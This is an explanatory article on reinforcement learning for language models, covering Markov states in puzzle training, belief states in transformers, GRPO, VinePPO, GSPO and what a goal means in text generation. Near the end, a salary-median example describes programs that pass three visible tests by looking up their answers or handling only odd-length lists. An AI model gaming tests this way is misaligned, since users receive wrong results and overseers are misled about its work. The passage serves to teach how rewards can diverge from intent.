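Yuan and Xie argue that the lack of compact states holds language models back. They start from a debate about whether RL teaches language models anything new. A growing number of studies find that it mostly makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, whereas RL systems for board games have discovered strategies that no human had taught them. Yuan and Xie think the difference arises because a board-game system works from the current position, while a language model works from everything it has written.

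The first experiment uses a combination lock, a chain of ten states with two possible moves at each. The right move leads to the next state and the wrong one leads back to the start. Every move subtracts a point until the lock opens. Two small networks trained with the same algorithm, one given the current state and the other given the list of moves so far. The network given the state learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one given the moves had still not reached the end after 800,000.

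The lock exaggerates the problem because working out its current state from the moves requires knowing which moves were right, which is what the network had to learn. The main experiments avoid this by using puzzles whose current board can be worked out from the rules, the opening board and the moves. In Sudoku, the player completes a nine-by-nine grid of numbers. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In Futoshiki, the player fills a five-by-five grid with numbers that satisfy "greater than" and "less than" signs. The Sudoku puzzles had six blanks, which a player can fill in any order, so each puzzle has 64 correct boards, including the opening and finished ones, but 1,957 sequences of correct moves.

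Yuan and Xie fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on example solutions. They then trained each with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The terminal reward was 1 for a solved puzzle. Some models saw the opening board and the list of moves, some saw only the current board, and some saw the current board with all earlier boards and moves. The real puzzle program updated the board during training, but a separate language model predicted each new board in the tests. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles.

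| Model | What it saw | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Opening board and moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board and history | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Opening board and moves | 0.0% | 1.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board | 86.0% | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board and history | 83.0% | 43.6% | 67.4% |

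On puzzles harder than those in training, the models given only the current board again did better than those given only the moves, though the margin varied. Qwen2.5-3B scored 66.9% with the board against 0.0% with the moves on Sokoban, but only 28.3% against 24.9% on Futoshiki.

The results also bear on the debate over whether RL gives models new abilities. Before RL, the Qwen3-4B model given the current board solved 11% of the Futoshiki puzzles at least once in 128 attempts. After RL, it solved 85%. The version given the moves went from 5% to 7% on Futoshiki and fell from 22% to 4% on Sokoban. On Sudoku, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B models already solved nearly every puzzle at least once before RL, so they had little room to improve.

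Most of the gain came from seeing the current board, but dropping the history usually helped further, even though the history can only add information. Yuan and Xie suggest that the extra text gives the model misleading correlations to learn. They then took the Qwen3-4B models trained with both inputs and removed one input at a time to see which the models relied on. Without the current board, success fell to 0.0% on Sudoku and Futoshiki and 1.7% on Sokoban. Without the history, it fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku and from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki. They conclude that these models rely mainly on the current board. On Sokoban, however, removing the history cut success from 58.2% to 3.1%, so that model either depended on the history or failed because the prompt format was unfamiliar.

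### Finding the reward or recognising the board

A model that sees only the moves could fail because it solves too few puzzles in training to discover which moves are good, or because it discovers this for some histories but fails to apply it to others that lead to the same board. To tell these apart, Yuan and Xie trained models with the true advantage of every move. The advantage is how much better a move is than what the policy does on average from the same state, and RL normally has to estimate it from scores. For Sudoku and Futoshiki, they set the advantage to 0 for a move that kept the puzzle solvable and −1 for any other, measured against perfect play.

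With this help, the Qwen3-4B model that saw the moves reached 54.8% on Futoshiki, against 64.8% for the one that saw the current board, which narrowed the gap from 75 points to 10. These runs skipped the initial fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the model's main difficulty on Futoshiki was learning from a rare reward at the end. On an easier version of Sokoban, information about the worth of every move did almost nothing for the Qwen2.5-3B model that couldn't see where the boxes were. It scored 0.2%, against 94.2% for the one that saw the current board.

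Yuan and Xie also prove two upper bounds on how far training can fall short of the best policy, one for learning from histories and one for learning from states. Both bounds include the error in the estimated advantages, multiplied by a measure of coverage. Coverage is poor when the best policy often reaches situations that the current policy rarely reaches. In learning from histories, a situation is a whole sequence of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. In learning from states, a situation is only the current board and the next move, so the same data can cover far more of the situations that the best policy reaches.

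The bound for states has an extra term, 2H³ε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the chance of predicting the next state wrongly. For ten steps and ε = 0.001, this term is 2, out of a maximum total reward of 10. For 1,000 steps, ε must be below one in two million for the term to be smaller than the maximum reward of 1,000. The bound is therefore informative for long tasks only if the predictor is almost perfect.

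Coverage also improves only where several histories lead to the same state. This happens in Sudoku but not along the winning route of the combination lock, which the paper uses to illustrate the theory, because only one sequence of nine moves reaches the lock's tenth state. The coverage terms in the two bounds are therefore equal there for any policy, so the advantage of seeing the state must have another cause. Perhaps a network can estimate the values of ten states more accurately than those of a thousand lists of moves.

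### The ban on written reasoning

The models in the puzzle experiments all had to give their next move without any written reasoning. Yuan and Xie required this because a model that could reason often forecast future boards in its text, which would have made the comparison less clear. In one of their examples, they ask Qwen3-4B for a single Sudoku move with reasoning switched on. It works through the grid, finds four cells whose numbers it can determine and then picks one.

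The rule makes sense for isolating the effect of the state, but it removes a reasoning model's usual way of tracking a board. The experiment shows that models that can write only moves do much better when they are given the board. It leaves open how much they would gain from writing down the board themselves, as ordinary reasoning models can.

The puzzles also have compact states that everyone knows in advance. Yuan and Xie propose states for other tasks, such as the set of lemmas proved so far in mathematics, or the latest draft when a model revises its own answer. These states are more likely to omit something the model needs. If a user has asked for a sentence to be removed, the latest draft no longer contains it, and a model that sees only that draft may put it back. Yuan and Xie warn that a short summary isn't automatically Markov.

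Supervised training gives a further reason for caution. When Yuan and Xie trained the models on a larger set of example solutions, without RL, including the history no longer made much difference. Qwen3-4B solved 56.2% of Sokoban attempts with the current board alone and 53.6% with the history as well. For Qwen2.5-3B, the history helped on Sudoku and Futoshiki. Seeing the board still made a large difference on Sokoban, where Qwen3-4B solved only 2.2% of attempts from the moves alone.

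On Futoshiki, however, Qwen3-4B reached 57.9% from the moves alone, compared with 0.1% after RL. So the network could act well on a list of moves, but it did not learn to do so through RL. Using histories as states hurts performance most when the model has to discover good moves from rare rewards.

### Belief states inside transformers

A table with one entry per prefix would share nothing between prefixes, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. A training step on one prefix therefore changes the probabilities at others, especially those that the network maps to similar vectors. If equivalent prefixes have similar vectors, the network recovers some of the sharing that the prefix tree lacks.

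In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers represent belief states. They generated text from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. As in a POMDP, the best possible predictor keeps a belief about the hidden state and updates it after every token.

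One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit is 0 with probability 0.5 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 0.25 chance of being 0 in the second. So 01 and 10 lead to the same prediction for the next token but different beliefs about where the process is in its cycle. The observer has the same belief after 001 as after 01, so a good predictor can treat those two sequences as one state.

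Shai and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next token, on text from two other processes. They then looked for the beliefs in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer at each position in the text. For a process with three hidden states, they fitted a linear map from this 64-number vector to the correct beliefs. The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the map recovered it closely. The map also worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

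The other process writes two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about this process's state, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next-token prediction. Training rewards this because those distinctions may be needed to predict tokens several steps later. For this process, the beliefs were spread over several layers, and no single layer contained them all.

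These processes had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates. They also point out that the full set of beliefs for natural language would not fit in the residual stream without compression. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) followed up with a theory of how attention modifies the ideal updates.

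*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extended the finding to open-source language models that were given the hidden Markov text only in their prompts. A linear map again recovered the beliefs from the residual stream, and changing them changed the models' predictions. The paper cautions that this effect might come only from the part of the belief that determines the next token. It also used processes chosen for their low randomness and distinctive geometry, so other processes may give different results.

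A successful linear map doesn't guarantee that the network merges all the right histories. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this through the model's behaviour, using processes whose true states are known. It checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and whether it finds the continuations that distinguish two sequences that lead to different states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites evidence from such tests that models can pass the standard checks for a world model and still have an incoherent state.

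This helps explain the puzzle results. Pretraining gives feedback on every token of an enormous amount of text, which is enough for a network to learn that many different histories are equivalent. RL on an unfamiliar puzzle gives only one reward per attempt, and at first it is nearly always 0. A model that hasn't already learned to track the board therefore has little chance of learning to do so during RL.

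### Letting the model write its own state

Delethink deletes old reasoning at the end of each chunk. Unlike in the puzzle experiments, the model has to write its own state. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using chunks of 8,000 tokens with 4,000 carried over, up to 24,000 in total. It matched or beat a model trained to reason over 24,000 tokens with nothing deleted. When both models reasoned for longer than in training, the ordinary one soon stopped improving, while the Delethink one kept improving up to 128,000 tokens.

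The method also saves computation, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on a single H100 processor would take 27 months with the ordinary method and 7 months with Delethink.

Existing models could often work this way without special training. With 16,000-token chunks, Qwen3-30B did at least as well as it did with its full reasoning available, and GPT-OSS-120B did almost as well. With 8,000-token chunks, both did worse than with their full reasoning. So for these problems, most of the old reasoning can be dropped, and the models already tend to restate what later steps depend on. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that the models learned this from human reasoning in their training data, which also carries results forward in words.

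Delethink stops the state from growing, but two runs will almost never carry over the same text, because there are so many possible texts of 4,000 tokens. Any sharing between runs therefore still depends on the network treating different texts alike.

Tasks also differ in how much the model can discard. Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords to try to make the method fail, because the solver has to remember every word found so far. Without special training, the two large models did about as well with deletion as without it on seven-by-seven grids. They did worse with deletion on fourteen-by-fourteen grids, where the words already found may not fit in the carried-over text.

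## Does dividing a completion into steps do any work in training?

The puzzle experiments changed the model's input. Ordinary training doesn't, so describing a completion as a series of steps matters there only if it affects which tokens get credit for a good score. The rival bandit view treats the prompt as the only state and the whole completion as a single action, which is scored at once. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A player chooses a machine, pulls the lever and collects the payout, and nothing carries over to the next pull.

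In the bandit view, the toy model has seven actions, one for each completion. A real model has too many completions to list, but the simplest training methods only need the model to sample one and a scorer to score it. Chan and colleagues correctly object that the bandit view allows no feedback on individual tokens, but several standard methods give no such feedback anyway.

### Two descriptions of the same update

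Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected score fastest. The expected score is the sum of π(y ∣ x)R(x, y) over all completions, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The direction is therefore:

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y ∣ x)]

In practice, a program draws some completions and pushes up the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. This formula treats the completion as one action. But a completion's probability is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

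log π(y ∣ x) = log π(y₁ ∣ s₁) + log π(y₂ ∣ s₂) + … + log π(yₙ ∣ sₙ)

Substituting the sum into the gradient gives:

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y₁ ∣ s₁) + … + R(x, y) ∇log π(yₙ ∣ sₙ)]

When every token gets the final score as its credit, the update for the token-level MDP matches the bandit update for each sampled completion, not only on average, so the same code implements both.

Most methods also subtract a baseline from the score, such as the average score for that prompt, so that training lowers the probability of below-average completions. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all completions must add up to 1. It only makes the update less noisy.

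Equal credit can look unfair. Suppose the reward is again 1 for containing a b, so that the toy's average score is 0.45, and the toy writes ab. Both tokens get a credit of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, even though starting with a was a mistake, because it lowered the chance of a b from 0.45 to 0.3. A fairer credit for each token is its advantage, which here is the change in value the token causes.

| Token in the completion ab | Equal credit | Change in value |
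|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 |
| b | 0.55 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 |

The changes in value add up to 0.55, which is the final score minus the starting value. *OPPO* (2026) calls this total a credit budget and examines how to distribute it over the tokens.

Over many runs, the errors in equal credit average out. Among runs that begin with the token a, that token gets a credit of 0.55 in the 30% that end up with a b and −0.45 in the 70% that don't. The average is 0.3 × 0.55 − 0.7 × 0.45 = −0.15, which equals the change in value. For the b, the two columns differ by 0.15, but the difference is the same for every token that could follow a, so it acts as a baseline and cancels out on average. Dividing the completion into steps therefore doesn't change the average update, but it can reduce the noise if something supplies good values for the prefixes.

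### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in the puzzle experiments, gives all tokens in a completion equal credit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made it popular by using it to train the reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G completions, which get scores r₁ to r_G. Every token in completion i then has the same estimated advantage:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

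Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58, even if the wrong answer began with several correct lines. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

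A proper baseline shouldn't include the completion's own score, but the group mean does. Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of completions in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the update more, because it gives some prompts more weight than others.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice before GRPO, estimates the value of each prefix with a second network, called a critic, that is often as large as the model. GRPO has no critic, which saves computation. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), methods without a critic effectively reduce generation to a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the player sees some information, here the prompt, before choosing.

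### Is this still reinforcement learning?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO hardly needs the RL framework. They say two assumptions make the token-level MDP "degenerate": a state is just the prompt plus the actions so far, and every token gets an equal share of the credit for the final reward.

Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO's objective by dropping the penalty for drifting from the reference model and ignoring GRPO's limits on large updates. Because all tokens in a completion have the same advantage, it can move outside the sum over tokens. With scores of 0 or 1, all right answers to a question share one positive advantage, A⁺, and all wrong answers share one negative advantage, A⁻. Training then raises the log-probability of right answers with weight A⁺ and lowers that of wrong answers with weight A⁻. They point out that this is close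 to filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model generates answers, a checker sorts them and the model trains on the ones that pass.

The update simplifies in this derivation only because every step gets equal credit. PPO with an accurate critic uses the same states, but its update doesn't simplify this way.

The equivalence was tested by training two small models, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on two tasks. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and in Countdown the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The models improved greatly.

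| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Approximate accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.5B | 0.6% | 65% |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 22.7% | 85% |
| Countdown | 0.5B | 4.5% | 45% |
| Countdown | 1.5B | 9.7% | 70% |

On GSM8K, filtered fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO, whether it used both right and wrong answers or only right ones. On Countdown, fine-tuning on right answers did slightly better than GRPO with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger one. Training only to lower the probability of wrong answers did much worse on Countdown.

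Samineni and colleagues ran each method with only two random seeds, so they could easily have missed a modest difference between methods. Their models were also small, so the results provide little evidence about long training runs of large models.

The supervised fine-tuning in this comparison is also closer to RL than the paper's title suggests. Supervised fine-tuning usually means imitating text that somebody else has supplied, but in these experiments the model kept generating new answers as it trained. Raising the log-probability of its right answers and lowering that of its wrong ones, with a weight of 0.5 on each, is close to following the policy gradient with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. Using only the right answers is close to following it with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. The result still supports the claim that GRPO can do without a step-by-step MDP.

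They also argue that GRPO makes answers longer for a reason unrelated to better reasoning. The version of GRPO they study divides each completion's update by its length. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058. Dividing by length therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token and reinforces short right answers most. When the 1.5B model trained on Countdown, its wrong answers grew longer while its right answers stayed at about the same length, as this argument predicts.

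The bias comes from dividing by length, though, not from giving every token equal credit. Without the division, every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58 however long the answer is. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division. Another possible explanation for the Countdown result is that, as a model improves, its remaining errors are increasingly on hard problems, where it may write more anyway.

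### Equal credit with unequal effects

GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage, but an update can make some of them more likely and others less likely. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the log-probability of every token before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, so many tokens in right answers became less likely and many in wrong answers became more likely. These reversals mostly stopped when they trained on right answers alone.

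They explain this by how tokens affect one another through the network's shared parameters. The effect is strongest between two occurrences of the same token when the model gave both a low probability. A phrase that appears in both right and wrong answers therefore gets opposing pushes that largely cancel, while a phrase that appears mainly in right answers gets a net push upwards. The pushes on the "a" at the start of the toy's completions also largely cancelled, with credits of 0.55 and −0.45 leaving a small net push downwards.

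Cheng and colleagues tested whether the remaining updates favour useful tokens by sampling continuations with and without a given token and comparing their scores. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher estimated value, on average, than tokens it had made less likely, in both right and wrong answers. So GRPO derives some token-level credit from scores for whole completions.

The cancellation works only when right and wrong answers to the same question are in the same update, and common training software often separates them at random. Cheng and colleagues kept them together and also balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers. The average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. It rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary GRPO run had collapsed partway through.

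### The best policy under a penalty

Everything so far concerns the direction of an update. One can also ask where training would end if it succeeded completely, and whether the answer depends on steps. With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, and with the prompt left out of the notation, the objective for a distribution p over completions is:

J(p) = E[R(y)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The expectation is over completions drawn from p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the same completions. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model. The optimum is:

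p\*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all completions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward:

R(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z

Putting this into the objective turns it into:

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

Nothing in the first term depends on p, and the second is at its best, 0, only when p equals p\*.

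In the toy example, with the earlier reward of 1 for bb alone and β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of bb by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, which turns 0.09 into 0.665. The other completions still total 0.91, so Z is 1.575. Dividing by Z gives bb a probability of 0.42. Every other completion's probability is multiplied by 0.63, so their proportions to one another stay the same.

That derivation uses no steps. But a language model can't raise the probability of bb directly, because it only has next-token probabilities to change. Rafailov and colleagues give the token-level form. Each prefix has a soft value V\*, which is the best expected score from there on after subtracting the penalty. For a finished completion, it equals the reward. For any other prefix s, it follows from the values one token later:

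V\*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a ∣ s) exp(V\*(s′)/β), summed over all next tokens a

Here s′ is s with a appended. A rule of this kind, which computes a state's value from those of its successors, is called a Bellman equation. The best policy is then:

π\*(a ∣ s) = π_ref(a ∣ s) exp((V\*(s′) − V\*(s))/β)

A token becomes more likely if it leads to a prefix with a higher soft value. In the toy, one works backwards from bb.

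| Prefix | Soft value | Chance of b next, before | Chance of b next, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| a | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The first b earns no reward of its own, but its probability nearly doubles because it can lead to bb. After an a, the next token's probabilities stay the same, because no completion that starts with a earns a reward. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.76 gives 0.42 again, so both descriptions have the same optimum. The token-level description also specifies what the model has to do at each prefix to reach it.

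Rafailov and colleagues use this to reinterpret Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of completions, one of which people preferred. The original derivation of DPO treats each completion as one action. They show that the resulting model still assigns each token a credit of β log(π\*(a ∣ s)/π_ref(a ∣ s)). In the toy example, the two tokens of bb get 0.31 and 0.46, which add up to 0.77, the reward minus the starting value of 0.23.

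Another approach is to redistribute the reward itself. Chan and colleagues divide the final score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weight on each one. If the shares always add up to the original score, every policy has the same expected total reward as before, so the best policy can't change. They report faster and more stable training with PPO.

### The same formula as conditioning

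The formula for p\* has the same form as Bayes' rule: it multiplies an initial distribution by a factor and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence, which makes the optimum the posterior.

One can get the toy's optimum this way without any training. Let the original model write completions, and let a filter keep every bb but only 13.5% of the others, because exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. The share of bb among the completions that pass is:

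0.09 / (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.135) ≈ 0.42

The distribution that maximises reward under the penalty is therefore also the original distribution conditioned on passing a filter. We consider what this means for the idea that such a model has a goal in the next section.

Korbak and colleagues think that RL is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They say that language models have no "notion of state", so maximising reward alone amounts to searching for the single best sequence, and the model's outputs lose their variety. They also point to a method that achieves comparable results by minimising a different divergence from a target distribution, and that can't be written as RL. In their view, the training works because it keeps the model close to a good distribution, and calling it RL merely redescribes it.

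The remark about states is true of their notation, which covers only whole sequences. If we treat the prefix as the state, we get the token-level form above, which has the same optimum. The step-by-step and Bayesian descriptions are therefore compatible.

How well the formula describes real training is less certain. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some experimental regularities, such as expected reward rising roughly with the square root of the divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and doubts that the exact result holds when the limit is only implicit. Many recent GRPO runs have no such penalty. Cheng and colleagues, for example, set β to 0. Their objective is then highest when the model writes only right answers, and if the model keeps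 some of its original variety, this is because training stopped before reaching the optimum or failed to find it.

### Estimating the value of an unfinished completion

Even if the two views give the same average update and the same optimum, dividing a completion into steps can still speed up training. This requires good estimates of how well an unfinished completion is going, which PPO's critic is supposed to provide.

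Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested how accurately the critic predicts a partial solution's chance of success. They had the model finish each partial solution to competition maths problems 256 times, which gave an accurate estimate to compare against. The critic for DeepSeekMath 7B often rated hopeless partial solutions highly and good ones poorly. Given five possible next steps, it rated the best one highest little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew as solutions went on. The researchers suggest that the critic can rely on memorisation for early steps because they resemble its training data, while later steps are more varied.

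Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with fresh samples. For each prefix s it wants to evaluate, it feeds s back into the model, generates K continuations and averages their scores:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

This relies on the prefix being the full state. A program can return to any earlier point just by supplying the text, whereas the environments in most RL research can only restart from the beginning. For a coding agent, the program would also have to restore the files. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that, even for plain text, running the text through the model again may not reproduce the original computation exactly.

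With K = 9, VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO or GRPO on both of Kazemnejad and colleagues' maths datasets. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the 1.1B model, and up to twice as long for the 7B model. Even so, the smaller model reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, and the 7B model did so with 2.8 times fewer updates and in 1.5 times less time. All methods trained on the same number of completions, but VinePPO also generated extra continuations, so time is the fairer comparison with PPO.

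VinePPO calculates one advantage for each reasoning step, such as a line of algebra, and gives it to all the tokens in that step, instead of estimating a value for every token. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, so there would often have been little to measure in a finer division.

More recent work confirms that critics are weak and looks for replacements that need less compute. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, measured the average error of value estimates on about 5,000 partial solutions to maths problems. On new problems, a critic based on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the average score of all attempts at the same problem, which GRPO uses. The critic's estimates in effect reflected how hard each problem was and contained almost no information about how a particular attempt was going.

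The Hista method reuses the completions that GRPO generates. To estimate a prefix's value, it finds points in other attempts at the same problem where the network's internal vectors were similar, and averages the outcomes of those attempts. This recovers some of the sharing between histories that compact states would provide. Across five kinds of task, its error ranged from 0.119 to 0.173, compared with 0.157 to 0.215 for the group average. Hista was about as accurate as estimating the value from two new continuations of each prefix.

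The better estimates led to modest gains in training. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and averaged the results on eight maths benchmarks. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters gained between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points. Three of four Qwen3 models gained between 1.3 and 2.3 points, and the fourth lost 0.4.

*Le Critique* (2026) notes that an inaccurate value leaves the average update correct if it serves only as a baseline, although it may add noise. Some versions of PPO also use the critic's predictions in place of part of the final score, and then the critic's errors bias the update. Researchers are still trying to improve critics. For conversations, *VETTA* (2026) estimates one value before each response and another before each token.

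### Back to whole sequences

Large training runs usually update the model several times on each batch of completions. After the first update, the model differs from the one that generated the batch. Algorithms correct for this using the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it does matter here whether they compute that ratio per token or per completion.

Suppose the toy model's original version produced bb, and training has since taken the model to the optimum above. The ratio for the completion is 0.42/0.09, or about 4.7, and the ratios for its two tokens are 1.9 and 2.5. Han and Hu explain that the ratio for the whole completion gives the correct average update. Token ratios correct for how often each token follows a given prefix, but not for how often the model reaches that prefix, so on average they give an update in a slightly different direction.

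The exact ratio has its own drawback because it multiplies small differences together. If each of 10,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio for the completion is about 22,000. A few completions can then dominate the update. PPO and GRPO instead use token ratios and clip them, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once its ratio has left a set range.

A team at Alibaba blames the token ratios for the sudden, often irreversible collapses that occur when GRPO trains very large models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Since the reward goes to the whole completion, so should the ratio. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses:

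(π_new(y ∣ x) / π_old(y ∣ x)) ^ (1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens. Taking the nth root keeps the ratio close to 1 for long completions, but the result is no longer the exact correction. For bb in the toy example, the result is 2.2 instead of 4.7. GSPO then clips whole completions instead of single tokens.

The researchers tested GSPO on a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components, or experts, for each token. After each update, about 10% of the experts the model used for the same text changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GSPO trained the model normally without the special procedure that GRPO needed. It discarded about a hundred times as many tokens through clipping as GRPO, yet reached higher scores in maths and programming with the same amount of computation. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

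GSPO's success may not be strong evidence for the bandit view, because the sequence ratio may not be why it works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B model with GSPO's clipping, once with the sequence ratio in the update and once without it. The learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper suggests that GSPO works because clipping whole completions keeps the new policy close to the old one.

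Methods that value single steps don't combine well with GSPO. When Chen and colleagues added Hista to it, the average score of a 1.5B model fell from 37.9% to 37.7%. They attribute this to a conflict between valuing intermediate states and optimising the whole response. But Zheng and colleagues offer a version of GSPO in which each token can have its own advantage, for tasks such as conversations with several turns.

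Some methods also use units between a token and a completion. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a whole reasoning trace as one piece, and divides the trace into segments instead. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* describes a trade-off in choosing the unit for methods that steer a model without retraining it. Treating each token as an action makes the sequence of decisions very long, while treating the whole response as one action leaves too many possible actions to search. The paper's method uses units that depend on the task, such as a sentence in a translation or a bug fix in a program.

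## What could count as a goal in text generation?

On the three-by-three grid, everyone uses "goal" to mean the top right square, but in text generation people use it for at least five things, which do not always coincide.

### One coding request

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, to use in a salary report. The median is the middle number once the list is in order, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. The company training the model scores its answers with three tests, which the model can read. All three happen to use lists of odd length.

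| Sense of "goal" | In this example |
|---|---|
| A set of finished texts | All completions whose program passes the three tests |
| A reward function | 1 for passing all three tests, 0 otherwise |
| A target distribution | A probability for every completion, such as the optimum under a penalty for leaving the reference model |
| An outcome outside the text | The salary report gives the right median |
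| An aim stated in the prompt | A function that returns the median of any list |

Suppose also that the reference model writes only four kinds of program and that β is 0.5. The penalised optimum from the previous section then multiplies the probability of each passing program by 7.39 and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

| Program | Reference probability | Reward | Target probability | Right for 101 salaries? | Right for 100 salaries? |
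|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the median correctly | 20% | 1 | 34.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts the list and returns one middle item | 30% | 1 | 52.1% | Yes | No |
| Looks up the answers to the three tests | 1% | 1 | 1.7% | No | No |
| Crashes | 49% | 0 | 11.5% | No | No |

Three programs pass the tests, but only one does what the prompt asks. The most likely program at the optimum is a wrong one that returns 50 instead of 40 for the salaries 20, 30, 50 and 90. A larger reward for passing would make crashes rarer, but it wouldn't change the relative probabilities of the three passing programs, because they all score the same. That wrong program would still be one and a half times as likely as the correct one.

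The outcome depends on facts that are not in the completion. The program that returns one middle item produces a correct report at a company with 101 employees, an odd number. Even a correct program produces a wrong report if somebody has pasted a row into the salary file twice.

The set and the reward agree here only because the score is 1 or 0. A set can't rank the texts outside it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* raises this problem using a grid with a goal square and a square on fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish a robot that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Similarly, the set of passing programs doesn't distinguish a program that crashes from one that deletes the salary file.

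They also separate what a designer, Alice, wants from the signal, including reward, that she uses to convey it to a learning agent, Bob. In the example, the company presumably wanted correct medians, but its three tests were a poor signal of that.

### A reward for every policy

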